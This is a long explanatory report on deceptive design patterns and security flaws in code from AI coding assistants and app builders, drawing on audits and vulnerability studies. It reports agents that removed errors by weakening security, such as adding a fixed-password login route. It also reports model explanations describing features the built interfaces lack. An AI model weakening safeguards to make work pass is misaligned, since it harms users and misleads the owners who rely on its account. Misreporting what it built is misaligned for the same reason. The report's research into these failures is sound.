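# Harmful design patterns in AI-generated code: possible safeguards and who should check

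## How harmful patterns get from a coding assistant into a product

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes or changes software from instructions in ordinary language. Its code often runs without error yet contains a harmful design pattern, which is a recurring feature of code or interface that works as built but harms the people who use the product. This can happen even when nobody involved wants to harm users.

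Suppose a shop owner asks a coding assistant for a membership sign-up page. The assistant quickly produces one that looks professional and lets customers join by entering a name and an email address. But the page has two problems that the owner didn't ask for. It has no close button, so a customer who only wants to buy a pair of shoes can't get past it without joining, and it has no explanation of how the shop will use the email address.

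The shop owner's page combines two defects found in real output. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four language models for ordinary parts of online shops. One of the resulting sign-up forms collected names and email addresses without explaining their use. Another, which appeared once a customer had put something in the cart, could not be closed.

### From training data to the customer's screen

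The path starts with the model developer, the company that trains the language model on a vast amount of text and code, much of it from the web. The shop owner then usually uses the model through a product made by someone else. Lin's *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, a research proposal from a 2026 workshop, distinguishes agents such as Cursor, which work directly on a body of code, from visual generators such as v0, which produce screens and components, and builders for novices such as Framer AI, which produce the pages, navigation and interaction logic. From here on, "app builder" means a service that turns a description into a working application and often hosts it too.

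The maker of the tool can add a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The shop owner normally doesn't see this prompt, though it can affect the page a good deal. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the user's message named only the component to build and the system prompt contained any business goals, so the same request could produce different pages.

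*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the next steps from 63 academic and informal sources and a week of trials with six tools. The user picks a tool and describes what they want. The model writes the code, the platform displays the result at once, and the user asks for changes until satisfied. People call this process vibe coding when the user accepts the code with little or no reading. Publishing is optional and sometimes takes little more than a click. The first request is usually vague, so the model's defaults fill in whatever the user left open, from the layout to the button text.

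| Party | What it sees | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test results and general usage, rarely the finished shop | Training data, further training, the model's default behaviour |
| Maker of the coding tool or app builder | The request, the code, often a live preview | The system prompt, any questions before building, any check before publishing |
| Developer (whoever instructs the assistant) | The preview and the model's explanation; the code only on reading it | The request, the corrections, the decision to accept |
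| Reviewer, if there is one | The code or page up for release | Approval or rejection |
| Releasing company | Sales, sign-ups, complaints | The business goal, the use of customer data, the decision to release |
| Host | The published files and the traffic | Whether the site goes online and stays there |
| End user | The page, at the moment of use | Whether to comply or leave |

In a large firm, seven different parties may fill these rows. A shop owner who uses an app builder is the developer, the reviewer and the releasing company, and the app builder may also be the host. The page can then go from request to public website with only two parties able to stop it.

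The two defects go unnoticed for different reasons. In a preview, the form without a close button looks like any other form, because whether it traps the customer depends on when it appears. Chen and colleagues' annotators all had a background in interaction design, but they could not settle many cases from the visuals alone, so the team had each model describe what would trigger the component and what a customer could do with it. The team could tell only from these descriptions that some of the forms would block a purchase.

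The notice about email addresses is missing because only the releasing company knows what it will do with the addresses. A model can request this information or leave a marked blank, but it cannot write a true notice without it. The shop will not find either defect in its figures after release, since a form that nobody can close may well bring in more sign-ups.

The only other guide for a shop owner who cannot read code is the explanation that many tools print beside the page. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) checked such explanations against 120 interfaces from five tools. About a quarter of the concrete design decisions described in the explanations were missing from the interfaces, and about a third were missing on tasks that depended on how the page behaves. An owner who reads that the form is "easy to dismiss" would still have to try dismissing it.

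### What counts as deceptive design

The sign-up page is an example of deceptive design, an interface that steers people into choices against their interests. The older name is dark patterns, which the designer Harry Brignull coined in 2010. Researchers and regulators later published so many overlapping lists of these patterns that *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merged ten of these lists into one scheme of 65 patterns on three levels: five general strategies, 25 angles of attack and 35 concrete means of execution. For example, obstruction is a strategy, the "roach motel" (easy to enter and hard to leave) is one of its angles, and an account that its owner cannot delete is one way to build a roach motel.

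The five strategies, each with an example from Chen and colleagues' generated components, are these:

- Interface interference favours some actions over others through the look or structure of the page, or keeps relevant information out of view. A sign-up form takes an email address and gives no word on its use.
- Forced action makes people do something extra before they can carry on. A membership window appears after the customer fills the cart and has no close button.
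- Social engineering plays on social pressure or common biases. A cancellation page dwells on the benefits the member is about to lose.
- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that would change a decision. A product shows a high rating without the number of reviews behind it.
- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be. A shopping cart has no button for removing an item.

Gray and colleagues define dark patterns by their effect on the user's ability to make a free and informed choice, "regardless of the designer's intent". That clause matters especially for generated code. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier definition of dark patterns as interfaces "maliciously crafted" to deceive, and observe that a model can now produce a dark pattern without any malicious designer. A definition that requires malice would exclude the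 shop owner's page, even though the page would restrict the customer's choice just as much.

The strategies overlap. Chen and colleagues classified the missing privacy notice as interface interference, where the ontology has an entry for hidden information, but the definition of sneaking also seems to fit. A window without a close button can count as forced action because users must register, or as obstruction because it leaves them no way back, a pattern that Chen and colleagues added to the scheme. The line between harmful design and ordinary marketing is also unclear. Their annotators counted red and green buttons meant to stir an emotion, which many shopkeepers would consider ordinary marketing. The totals for each strategy therefore depend heavily on the annotators' classification rules.

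The scheme works well in other settings. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026) applies it to screens in cars, where a driver often cannot walk away from the interface. But the scheme covers only how interfaces affect choices, so it leaves out patterns such as a customer database that anyone can read, which is harmful even though it deceives nobody.

### Why a model produces them unasked

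The usual explanation begins with the training data. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous number of examples, so patterns that are common in those examples become likely in its output. Online shops provide many bad examples. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues crawled about 11,000 shopping sites. Krauß and colleagues cite the study's estimate that at least 11.1% contained deceptive design, which was more likely on the more prominent sites. According to *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model can therefore reproduce a manipulative pattern as an ordinary convention of web design. Lin calls this an inherited trait. Human designers also pick up these patterns by copying whatever seems to work for successful sites.

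A commercial goal then makes such patterns more likely. Krauß and colleagues had 20 people use ChatGPT to build pages for an invented shoe shop. Each participant first got a plain page, then asked twice for more sales or more newsletter sign-ups. The researchers excluded any session in which the participant named a design element, such as a button or a colour, or used a word like "force", so the model chose how to meet the goal. Most of the first pages had no deceptive patterns, but every final page had at least one.

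When a prompt asks for more sales without specifying a method, the model has to choose one, and the familiar ones include countdown timers, invented reviews and warnings of low stock. In its replies to the participants, ChatGPT recommended urgency, scarcity and social proof by name. It also recommended free shipping and loyalty points, which are harmless if the shop honours them, so a model can pursue sales without deception. Models also produce deceptive designs when they have no sales goal. In Chen and colleagues' audit, business targets in the system prompt raised the share of deceptive components, but around half had a deceptive element even when the prompt favoured nobody's interests.

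How far imitation explains these patterns is uncertain, because none of these teams examined a training set; they inferred the cause from the output. The output also differs from the human-made shops it supposedly imitates. Those shops rely mostly on social engineering, while Chen and colleagues' components relied on interface interference and forced action. Part of that difference may come from the study's set-up, since an isolated component leaves little room for fake customer reviews. The study's system prompt also told the models to resemble a real shop closely, which encourages them to copy whatever real shops do.

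Imitation also explains a countdown timer better than a missing close button, because most pop-up windows on real sites have a close button. Omissions more likely happen because the request never mentioned an exit and the model built only what the request mentioned. Imteyaz and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They wrote tasks that implied usability needs without stating them. The tasks about behaviour called for 16 principles, such as user control and recovery from errors. ChatGPT built in six of these, Claude, Bolt and v0 built in one each, and Firebase Studio built in none.

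### Why the problem is systemic

A programmer who forgets a close button affects one shop's window, but a model that tends to leave it out will do so for shop owners everywhere who send it similar requests. The flaw is systemic in the sense that it comes from the model and recurs in many products at once, while each owner sees only their own page. As a hypothetical example, a model that omitted the close button from one sign-up page in ten would produce 10,000 pages without one for every 100,000 it generated.

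Shin and colleagues point to a precedent in Bootstrap and Tailwind, ready-made design frameworks that had already made websites look alike. But a team that adopts a framework knows it has done so, whereas a person who vibe-codes a site may believe the design is their own. The maker of a shared library can also issue a corrected version for every site to install. Generated code is a separate copy in each product, so releasing a better model doesn't repair products that are already online.

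Shin and colleagues also place part of the cause outside the model. They describe sameness as a "systemic outcome" of tools that put speed first, where the first plausible page appears within moments, nothing prompts the user to pause, and changing the page takes effort. A default spreads only if people accept it, and these tools make accepting it the easiest option.

The flaws also appear in more than one model. Krauß and colleagues replayed the prompts from five of their sessions on two other models of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both produced deceptive patterns, though Gemini produced far fewer. When Imteyaz and colleagues gave five tools the same tasks, the layouts and general appearance were similar, and the colours less so. They did not compare the tools with human designers, so it is hard to say how unusual that similarity is. Four of the five tools failed almost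 completely on the behavioural principles, which is stronger evidence of a shared weakness.

Still, the same request to a model can produce a clean page on one run and a page with a harmful design pattern on the next. A clean test page therefore doesn't assure the shop owner that the page customers get will also be clean.

### Three meanings of responsibility

Responsibility for the sign-up page involves three separate jobs, which arguments about AI-generated code tend to confuse. Someone has to check the page for the missing close button before customers see it. If the check fails or never happens, someone has to answer for the failure by explaining it to customers or a regulator and fixing it. Someone also has to pay for the damage, for instance by refunding memberships that people bought only to get past the window.

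Checking for a defect, answering for it and paying for it can fall to different parties. An inspector checks the lift in an office block, the building's owner answers to the tenants, and an insurer may pay. For the sign-up page, the app builder could run a check at publication, the shop owner could answer to customers, and a contract between them could divide the cost. The checker must be able to see the defect, whoever answers for it needs the power to change the product, and whoever pays needs the money.

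Much apparent disagreement comes from confusing the job of preventing harmful designs with the job of answering for them. Chen and colleagues urge model providers to prevent harm by building human values into their default instructions. When Krauß and colleagues asked their 20 participants who should be "held responsible" for the consequences of the design, 17 named the person who had prompted ChatGPT, in effect themselves. That view about responsibility is compatible with Chen and colleagues' proposal.

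Nearly all of the same participants held the person using the coding assistant responsible, but only four voiced concern about the fake reviews or the pressure on customers in the pages they had just made.

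## What audits of AI-generated shop pages found

Two research teams have measured how often language models add deceptive design to shop pages without being asked. One team had people build pages with ChatGPT. The other used no participants and collected hundreds of separate page components from several models. Both found deceptive design in a large share of the output, though the size of that share depends a good deal on what the researchers agreed to count as deceptive.

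### The shoe shop experiment

Krauß and colleagues recruited 20 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Ten of them built a product page for the invented shoe shop, and the other ten a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. In the two later rounds, the product group had to make customers more likely to choose the shop's own sneaker over other brands, and the checkout group had to get more newsletter subscribers. Everyone used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o and switched to a smaller version when a user reached the usage limit.

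The researchers call the prompts neutral because none of them told ChatGPT how to design the page. The later prompts did state a commercial goal, however, so only the first pages show what ChatGPT builds from a plain request. The team collected 50 sessions and kept 20, dropping those that included design instructions, were incomplete or appeared to come from bots.

Six of those 20 first pages had a deceptive pattern, usually a mild one, such as the shop's own shoe in first place. The 20 final pages had between one and nine each, with an average of five. Product pages averaged six and newsletter pages three.

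One of the sessions that reached nine patterns had started with just one, a banner that moved up and down to catch the eye. Its final page also had invented reviews, discounts, a deadline, and warnings of low stock and high demand. A comparison table gave an exact price for the shop's own shoe but only a vague price range for rival shoes.

Some of these patterns are much worse than others. In the final pages, the team counted 18 discounts, 17 cases of one option made visually prominent, 11 sets of testimonials, 11 limited-time messages and 7 low-stock warnings. Discounts are not in the ontology the team used for its labels. The researchers added them and three other patterns, and they concede that all four are arguable. Those four account for 30 of the 101 instances. A discount that the shop honours does no harm, and most shopkeepers would routinely put their own product first. Invented testimonials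 are harder to excuse. Krauß and colleagues count them among the patterns that break European law, and OpenAI's usage policy forbade them at the time.

Since the shop was fictitious, ChatGPT had to invent everything about it, including the prices. A real owner could replace the made-up reviews with real ones if they realised they should. But in 16 of the 20 sessions, ChatGPT's replies gave no hint of a problem. In three others, they gave only loose advice about adapting the page, such as using actual customer feedback "if available". The remaining session had the only real caution, that a pre-ticked newsletter box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions".

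Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the result, and the two who were unhappy complained about dated looks and broken features. Nine rated the morality of the design positively, five neutrally and six negatively. One of the nine thought it was fair to promote the shop's own shoe but noted that the page "invents fake reviews".

Participants disagreed about who had made the page, and eight named ChatGPT as its creator. They agreed much more about responsibility. Seventeen held the person prompting responsible, while two blamed the shop owner, reasoning that the owner had set the goal and the developer had only carried it out. So some people felt responsible for a design they didn't regard as their own work.

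By their own account, most of the participants (17) were at least competent in web development, but 15 were novices or near-novices on deceptive design. They may also have been more relaxed because no real customer would see the page.

For the five sessions that the researchers replayed on two other models, this table gives the number of deceptive patterns on each final page.

| Session | ChatGPT | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
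|---|---|---|---|
| Product page, ChatGPT's lowest count | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Product page, ChatGPT's joint highest count | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Product page, ChatGPT's joint highest count | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Newsletter page, ChatGPT's lowest count | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Newsletter page, ChatGPT's highest count | 7 | 5 | 0 |

These counts are not a reliable ranking of the models. The team picked three of the five sessions because ChatGPT had performed worst in them, so a rerun on any model, including ChatGPT, would probably have produced lower counts. Gemini's counts were also low because it sometimes proposed changes, such as pop-ups for customers who were about to leave, without putting them into the code. Claude gave the only explicit warning in the study, telling the user to consider the legal and ethical side of the "aggressive tactics" it had just built.

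Colin Gray, the lead author of the ontology, told Fast Company Middle East that the study was among the first to provide evidence of generative AI introducing deceptive patterns into designs. Twenty sessions with one shop are enough to show that this happens, but too few to estimate how often.

### From 20 pages to 1,080 components

In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) found at least one deceptive pattern in 115 of 312 AI-generated online shop components, or 37%. They sent GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and CodeLlama one-sentence requests for 13 parts of a shop, such as a search bar or a shopping cart. They sent each request under three system prompts, one favouring the company, one favouring the user and one favouring neither, and ran every combination twice. Three trained designers judged screenshots of the results and settled each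 label by majority vote.

*Deception at Scale*, the same team's 2026 audit, was more than three times as large. It tested four newer models on 15 components from an industry white paper, using the same three kinds of instruction and running each combination six times, for a total of 1,080 generated components. Of these, 603 (55.8%) had at least one deceptive design.

That headline figure includes components made under a business instruction, which scored higher than the rest. The rate without such an instruction was 52.5% (189 of 360 components), which is the better figure for a shop owner who asks for a page without mentioning a goal.

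DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate at 46.3%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta at 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.7%. After a correction for multiple comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 differed significantly from Grok and Gemini, while GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly from any other model. The two models with the highest rates were the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make a model better at deception. The evidence for this is weak because the comparison includes only two models of each kind, and GPT-4.1's rate was close to those of the reasoning models.

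Whether a component had a deceptive design depended much more on its type than on the model that generated it. All 72 banners advertising current deals had one, as did 95.8% of membership sign-ups and 81.9% of both membership cancellation pages and account creation forms. Only 5.6% of search panels had one, and the rate for order-tracking panels was slightly higher. The earlier audit found a similar pattern, with the highest rates in newsletter sign-ups (92%) and discount offers (88%). Deceptive designs are most common where the shop stands to gain something from the customer, such as a purchase, an email address or another month's fee.

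These averages weight every component on the list equally, so a list with more search panels and fewer banners would have produced a lower overall rate. They are also rates for single components. A working shop needs many components, so a shop assembled from this output would almost certainly contain a deceptive design, as all 20 of the final shoe shop pages did.

### What the annotators counted

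Much of the 55.8% rate reflects design choices milder than cheating the customer. Of the roughly 1,060 instances that annotators recorded in the 2026 audit, 226 were uses of colour, such as a bright green button for the option the shop prefers. Excluding these would lower the rate only by the share of components whose sole fault was colour.

Colour counted for much less in the earlier audit, where only about a dozen of the 175 labels concerned the colour of a button or a price. Login forms rarely or never had a deceptive pattern in that audit, but in the second, account sign-in ranked fifth of the 15 components and did not differ significantly from cancellation pages. Login forms probably didn't change that much between two generations of models. For the second audit, the team used a different labelling scheme and began asking each model to explain its design. These changes probably explain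 much of the rise from 37% to 55.8%, so the two figures can't show that newer models are worse.

Chen and colleagues credit the model's explanations with exposing forced registration and manipulative colour, which earlier studies had seldom reported. But the explanations can also mislead by making an ordinary button look deceptive. A shopkeeper may make a button orange because it looks nice, and an annotator who sees only the button would let it pass. When the model adds that the bright colour encourages a "beneficial action", and the action mainly benefits the shop, the same button looks manipulative, even though the customer sees an identical page.

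Imteyaz and colleagues found that such explanations sometimes describe features the interface lacks, so some of the labels may be based on behaviour the code would not produce.

The models' results look different if we count only the patterns that block the customer. The last two columns below come from the 2026 audit's counts for each strategy.

| Model | Components with any deceptive design | Interface interference | Forced action and obstruction |
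|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 101 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 122 | 36 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 60.4% | 139 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.7% | 150 | 28 |

Gemini has the highest overall rate of harmful design patterns but the fewest that force or obstruct users. DeepSeek-V3, which has the lowest overall rate, has about twice as many of these as Gemini. A shop owner who cares most about windows that trap customers would therefore choose a different model than an owner who goes by the overall rate.

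The earlier audit comes closest to measuring how common that defect is. Its annotators found 41 pop-ups without a close button among 312 components, or 13%. They also found 24 newsletter or membership sign-ups with no terms or privacy policy, four membership forms with a costly plan already selected, and three carts that gave no way to remove an item or go back to the shop. The 13% may be too high because the system prompt told every model to place its component at the top of the screen, which could have made some forms look like pop-ups when they could have sat harmlessly in the page.

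The same prompt forbade placeholder text. A model asked for a banner with "current deals" had no information about any deal, so it had to make one up, with no real end date to include. Nineteen components in that audit announced a limited offer without saying when it ended. In a real shop, some of those banners would become accurate once the owner filled in the date, and the rest would go online unchanged.

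Other features of the method also lower the count. The components in the 2026 audit had no JavaScript, the language that makes a page respond to what a visitor does, so they could not restart a countdown at zero or open a window as the customer tried to leave. The shoe shop pages did use JavaScript, and some of them had such a window.

When three of the annotators labelled a second batch of components under the same scheme, their agreement averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so careless labelling does not explain these results. But people can agree closely when applying a strict rule, and their agreement does not show whether the rule should count a coloured button as deception.

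### Whether human designers do any better

Chen and colleagues compare each strategy's share of all dark pattern instances in the generated components with its share in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, the 2019 crawl of shopping sites. Interface interference made up more than half of the instances in the generated components and only 5.6% of those in the human-made shops.

The crawl was poorly suited to measuring interface interference. Its software opened product pages, put items in the cart and went on towards the checkout, splitting each page into small pieces of text. It collected about 13 million pieces, merged the duplicates and grouped the remaining 1.3 million by wording so that researchers could look for suspicious groups. The grouping ignored colour and style, so a bright green "Add to cart" button and a plain grey one became the same entry. The researchers left patterns that depend on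 colour or style to future work.

The crawl's 5.6% figure therefore leaves out most of what the annotators of generated pages were looking at. It represents 101 of 1,818 instances. Of those 101, 67 are pressured selling, such as a florist's page with the largest bouquet already selected, and only 25 are visual interference, which the researchers came across while examining the text for other reasons.

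The crawl relied on a text search, so it would also have missed omissions such as the lack of a close button or privacy notice. It visited only product, cart and checkout pages, so it never reached the membership cancellation process, where generated components did especially badly.

A text search easily finds messages such as "only 3 left" or "offer ends soon". The ontology counts urgency, scarcity, social proof and shaming as social engineering, and together they make up about 91% of the crawl's instances. Some of the difference between people and models therefore comes from the different methods used to find the patterns. The shoe shop pages support this reading, since they were whole pages like those in the crawl and more than half of their instances were also social engineering.

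Concluding from the crawl's 11.1% and the audit's 55.8% that models are five times as deceptive as people would be even less sound. The crawl counted whole shops and produced a lower bound, while the audit counted single components under broader rules. A fair test would have the same annotators label a mix of human-made and generated components without knowing which were which. Neither team did this, so it is unknown whether the shop owner would have been safer with a human designer.

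The crawl also checked whether the messages were true. Neither AI audit could do this, because a generated component has no stock or sale behind it and its claims can't be tested until a shop uses it. The team returned every four hours for five days to pages with changing messages. It found that 157 of 393 countdown timers were false, because the timer restarted with the same offer or the offer remained available after the deadline. The team could show that 17 of 632 low-stock messages were false.

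The crawl also revealed an older way for deception to spread, through shared software. Eight of the 17 shops with false stock figures used third-party code to generate them, including two popular add-ons for the shop platform Shopify. The team identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with deceptive patterns. Shops had to install such add-ons, though, whereas an owner who asks a model for a sign-up page hasn't chosen any such tool.

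### Newer models and app builders

All the models in these audits date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. It is hard to guess from the old results whether the replacements do better, since even models from the same family can rank differently. A Gemini model had the fewest deceptive patterns in the shoe shop replay, and a later Gemini model had the highest rate in the 2026 audit, though the two studies counted different things.

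No completed audit of AI-generated shop pages appears to cover 2026 models or the app builders through which many people now use them. Lin has proposed an audit that would include app builders, but has not reported results. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (Pandey, 2026) describes a program that crawls websites and flags deceptive patterns. Such a program could help with an audit, but it can't easily identify which pages are AI-generated.

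The gap matters because an app builder's system prompt, ready-made components and publishing step could each make the finished page better or worse than the bare model's output. Pages from these tools also reach the public. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports that 96% of the vibe-coded applications in its sample were web applications, and that 984 of the 8,695 web applications were live.

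Researchers are already comparing app builders on other qualities, such as how easy their code is to maintain. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) estimates the time needed to fix structural faults in three projects from each of three builders, at 941 minutes for v0, 1,688 for Replit and 3,771 for Lovable. A program can find such faults by analyzing the code, but someone checking for a membership window with no way out would have to decide what counts as a way out and then try to leave.

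## Insecure and inaccessible code from the same tools

The shop owner's sign-up page also needs code that customers never see, which stores their names and addresses and controls who can read them. This code can be harmful too. If it lets a stranger read the customer list, the page still looks normal in the preview and customers can still sign up.

Security flaws are easier to establish than deceptive design. Annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a green button manipulates anyone, but a tester who opens a customer list without a password has shown that the flaw is real. The results still depend considerably on which tasks and products researchers choose to test.

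### One flaw, line by line

Suppose the shop's page displays the latest customer review, and the assistant writes these two lines of JavaScript:

```
const review = await loadLatestReview()
reviewBox.innerHTML = review.text
```

The first line fetches a review that a visitor typed. The second inserts it into the page with `innerHTML`, so the browser treats the text as part of the page's code. A review like "Great shoes" appears as expected, but an attacker can submit one with an image tag containing a command that every later visitor's browser will run. This flaw, called cross-site scripting, could let the attacker show customers a fake login form and steal their passwords, for example.

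The fix is to change one word in the second line:

```
reviewBox.textContent = review.text
```

The browser now displays the review as plain text, so the attacker's command shows up as odd characters and does nothing. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, notes that the fix almost always follows this pattern and that modern web frameworks apply it by default. Still, a shop owner who tests the page with ordinary reviews will see no difference between the safe and unsafe versions.

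### How often models write insecure code

In 2021, before the term "vibe coding" existed, Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that completed code as programmers typed, on tasks that targeted known types of security weakness. About 40% of its completions were vulnerable, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*.

Veracode, which sells code scanning, has run a similar test several times since July 2025. It gives models ordinary programming tasks in four languages, without mentioning security, and checks the code for four kinds of flaw. In the 2025 study, 45% of the generated code had a known flaw. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), published in July, reported almost no change. On average the models passed 56% of the tasks, with scores from 50% for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max to 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.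 Nearly all the code compiled. Models built for coding did no better than general ones.

In October, Veracode (2026) reported its first meaningful gain, an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Vonk compares the results for each kind of flaw, which are less encouraging.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Passed, July 2026 | Passed, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | An attacker can undo the encryption | 87% | 87.4% |
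| SQL injection | A visitor's text becomes a database command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | A visitor's text becomes part of the page's code | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | A visitor's text enters the program's activity record unfiltered | 12% | 12.6% |

Only cross-site scripting improved noticeably, and models still failed more than four-fifths of those tasks. A simple average of the four rows rose by about one point, from 49% to 50%, while Veracode's overall figure rose by six. Vonk could not reconcile the numbers either, but notes that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so adding stronger models may explain part of the gain.

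The July release has a similar problem. Small, medium and large models averaged 51%, 51% and 53%, so the overall average could be 56% only if the breakdown covers different models or weights them differently. The October release also gives the previous high as 68%, although Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. If those tests are comparable, the best score rose by only one point in a year.

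The difference between the two weakest rows probably matters more than the average. A model can usually avoid cross-site scripting by copying a familiar safe line, but to avoid log injection it has to identify which data came from a visitor and trace that data through several functions, and perhaps a database. A model that has learned safe patterns from its examples can therefore still fail when the safe choice depends on the rest of the program.

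Veracode has a commercial interest in these results, and its July release ends by recommending its own products. It also tested the models without the extra tools or human review that might catch a flaw before the code is released. The direction of its findings is still plausible, because a separate test found an even larger gap between working code and secure code.

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes that test. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave 200 tasks from two established benchmarks to two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The models produced working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to test. So each model produced working but vulnerable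 code for at least 47% of the tasks. Another security company, Checkmarx, funded the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

Code that avoids the expected flaw is not necessarily secure, since it may have a different one. *SecureVibeBench*, an academic benchmark, checks for both. Its tasks recreate the point at which a human programmer introduced a real vulnerability. It tests for that vulnerability by running an attack known to exploit it, and looks for new risks with static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it). It sorts answers into four groups: code that fails, code that works but has the known vulnerability, code that works but adds a new security risk, and code that works and is secure. By that stricter standard, the share of secure answers in Kabanov's test would be the same or lower.

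All of these tests use tasks on which security is easy to get wrong. They show that models often write insecure code when a task allows it, but many parts of a shop's code don't present that risk. Finding out how often finished products are unsafe requires examining the products themselves.

### Flaws in live applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* looked for vulnerabilities in 200 web applications that were already online. The team chose them at random from a collection of open-source projects made with Claude Code or Lovable, in which the AI had written at least 90% of the code. It found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the applications (91%), and a vulnerable application typically had six.

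The team ran four automatic audits of each application, using two AI agents with two sets of security instructions. These produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Another agent then traced each distinct problem through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live site. Two of the researchers reviewed what was left and kept the 1,186 vulnerabilities that both judged exploitable. They rated about two-thirds of these high or critical in severity.

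The most common problem was broken access control, where an application lets people see or do things they shouldn't. It affected 64% of the applications, including a healthcare provider's site that exposed a large amount of customer information. Injection flaws, which include cross-site scripting, affected 54%, and 51.5% had flaws in how they verified users' identities.

One login page shows how simple such a failure can be. Its code reads the visitor's email address and password and looks up the account for that address. A comment then marks where a password check should go once the database has somewhere to store passwords, and the last line logs the visitor in. Nobody added the check, so anyone who knew a customer's email address could enter that customer's account. An owner who tested the page with the correct password would see it work.

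The team calls this a forgotten obligation, and it accounts for 50 of the vulnerabilities. Another 110 arose when an agent added a protection in one place and left it out elsewhere. In one application, the agent wrote a check for new requests but left 11 older entry points unguarded. A further 100 arose when an agent got rid of an error by weakening security. In one case, the normal login kept failing, so the agent added a second login route with a fixed password.

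Users rarely seem to have asked for the flaws. The team traced only nine vulnerabilities to an insecure instruction, though it could count only the instructions that remained in the project's files. One instruction was to "protect" a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which just shifts each letter along the alphabet, and then publish the encrypted key with the code.

A shop owner can't assume that a simple site is secure, because small projects had vulnerabilities too. Applications with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged about two vulnerabilities each, compared with 12 for those with more than 20,000 lines, but the small ones had almost four times as many per line.

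The 91% figure is strong evidence about these applications, but it may not hold for all AI-generated software. The sample covers only two tools and only projects whose code is public. The team also did not audit human-written applications in the same way. For reference, it reports rates from OWASP, an organisation that publishes a widely used list of web security risks. OWASP's rate for broken access control is 3.74%, far below the audit's 64%, but the team warns against comparing the two directly because they come from different kinds of software and different methods of finding flaws. As with deceptive design, it is unclear how much worse the AI did than human programmers would have.

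### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab runs the Vibe Security Radar, which tracks official public vulnerability notices and looks for those where an AI tool wrote the faulty code. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, published in April 2026, reported 74 confirmed cases, including 14 of critical severity and 25 of high severity.

The tracing relies on the history that software projects keep of every change. According to the Vibe Security Radar's description of its method, the program finds the change that fixed a vulnerability, works backwards to the change that introduced it, and looks there for an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. A language model then judges whether that change caused the vulnerability, since the tool may have edited the same file for another reason.

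This method misses a case if any part of the trail is missing. Some tools leave no signature, and developers can remove the signatures that other tools leave. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* also can't examine closed-source software or vulnerabilities without a public fix. When it listed 78 cases on 24 March 2026, it had scanned 46,831 notices but found a fix for only 24% of them, so it could not trace roughly 35,000 notices to anyone.

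The clearest example of undercounting is OpenClaw, an AI agent project with more than 300 security notices. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the lab, says that the project seems to have been heavily vibe-coded but has lost most traces of AI. The team could confirm only about 20 cases there, so Zhao treats the total of 74 as a lower bound. Dividing 74 by the number of notices would understate the share of AI-written flaws, because the remaining notices include an unknown number of them.

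The count can also be too high, since the language model that checks the cases may attribute a flaw to the wrong change. Such errors are probably few compared with the cases the Radar misses. A flaw in the shop owner's website would almost certainly never appear in it, because public notices mostly concern software that many people install.

Monthly cases rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech counted about 18 from May through the end of 2025. People were also using the tools more and letting them write larger parts of a program, so the rise doesn't show that the code was getting worse. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the Radar's cases, but Georgia Tech attributes this partly to their having the clearest signatures, so its counts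 can't be used to rank the tools.

The Radar establishes that flaws introduced by AI reach software people use, which no benchmark can show, but it provides little evidence of how common those flaws are.

### Pages that disabled people cannot use

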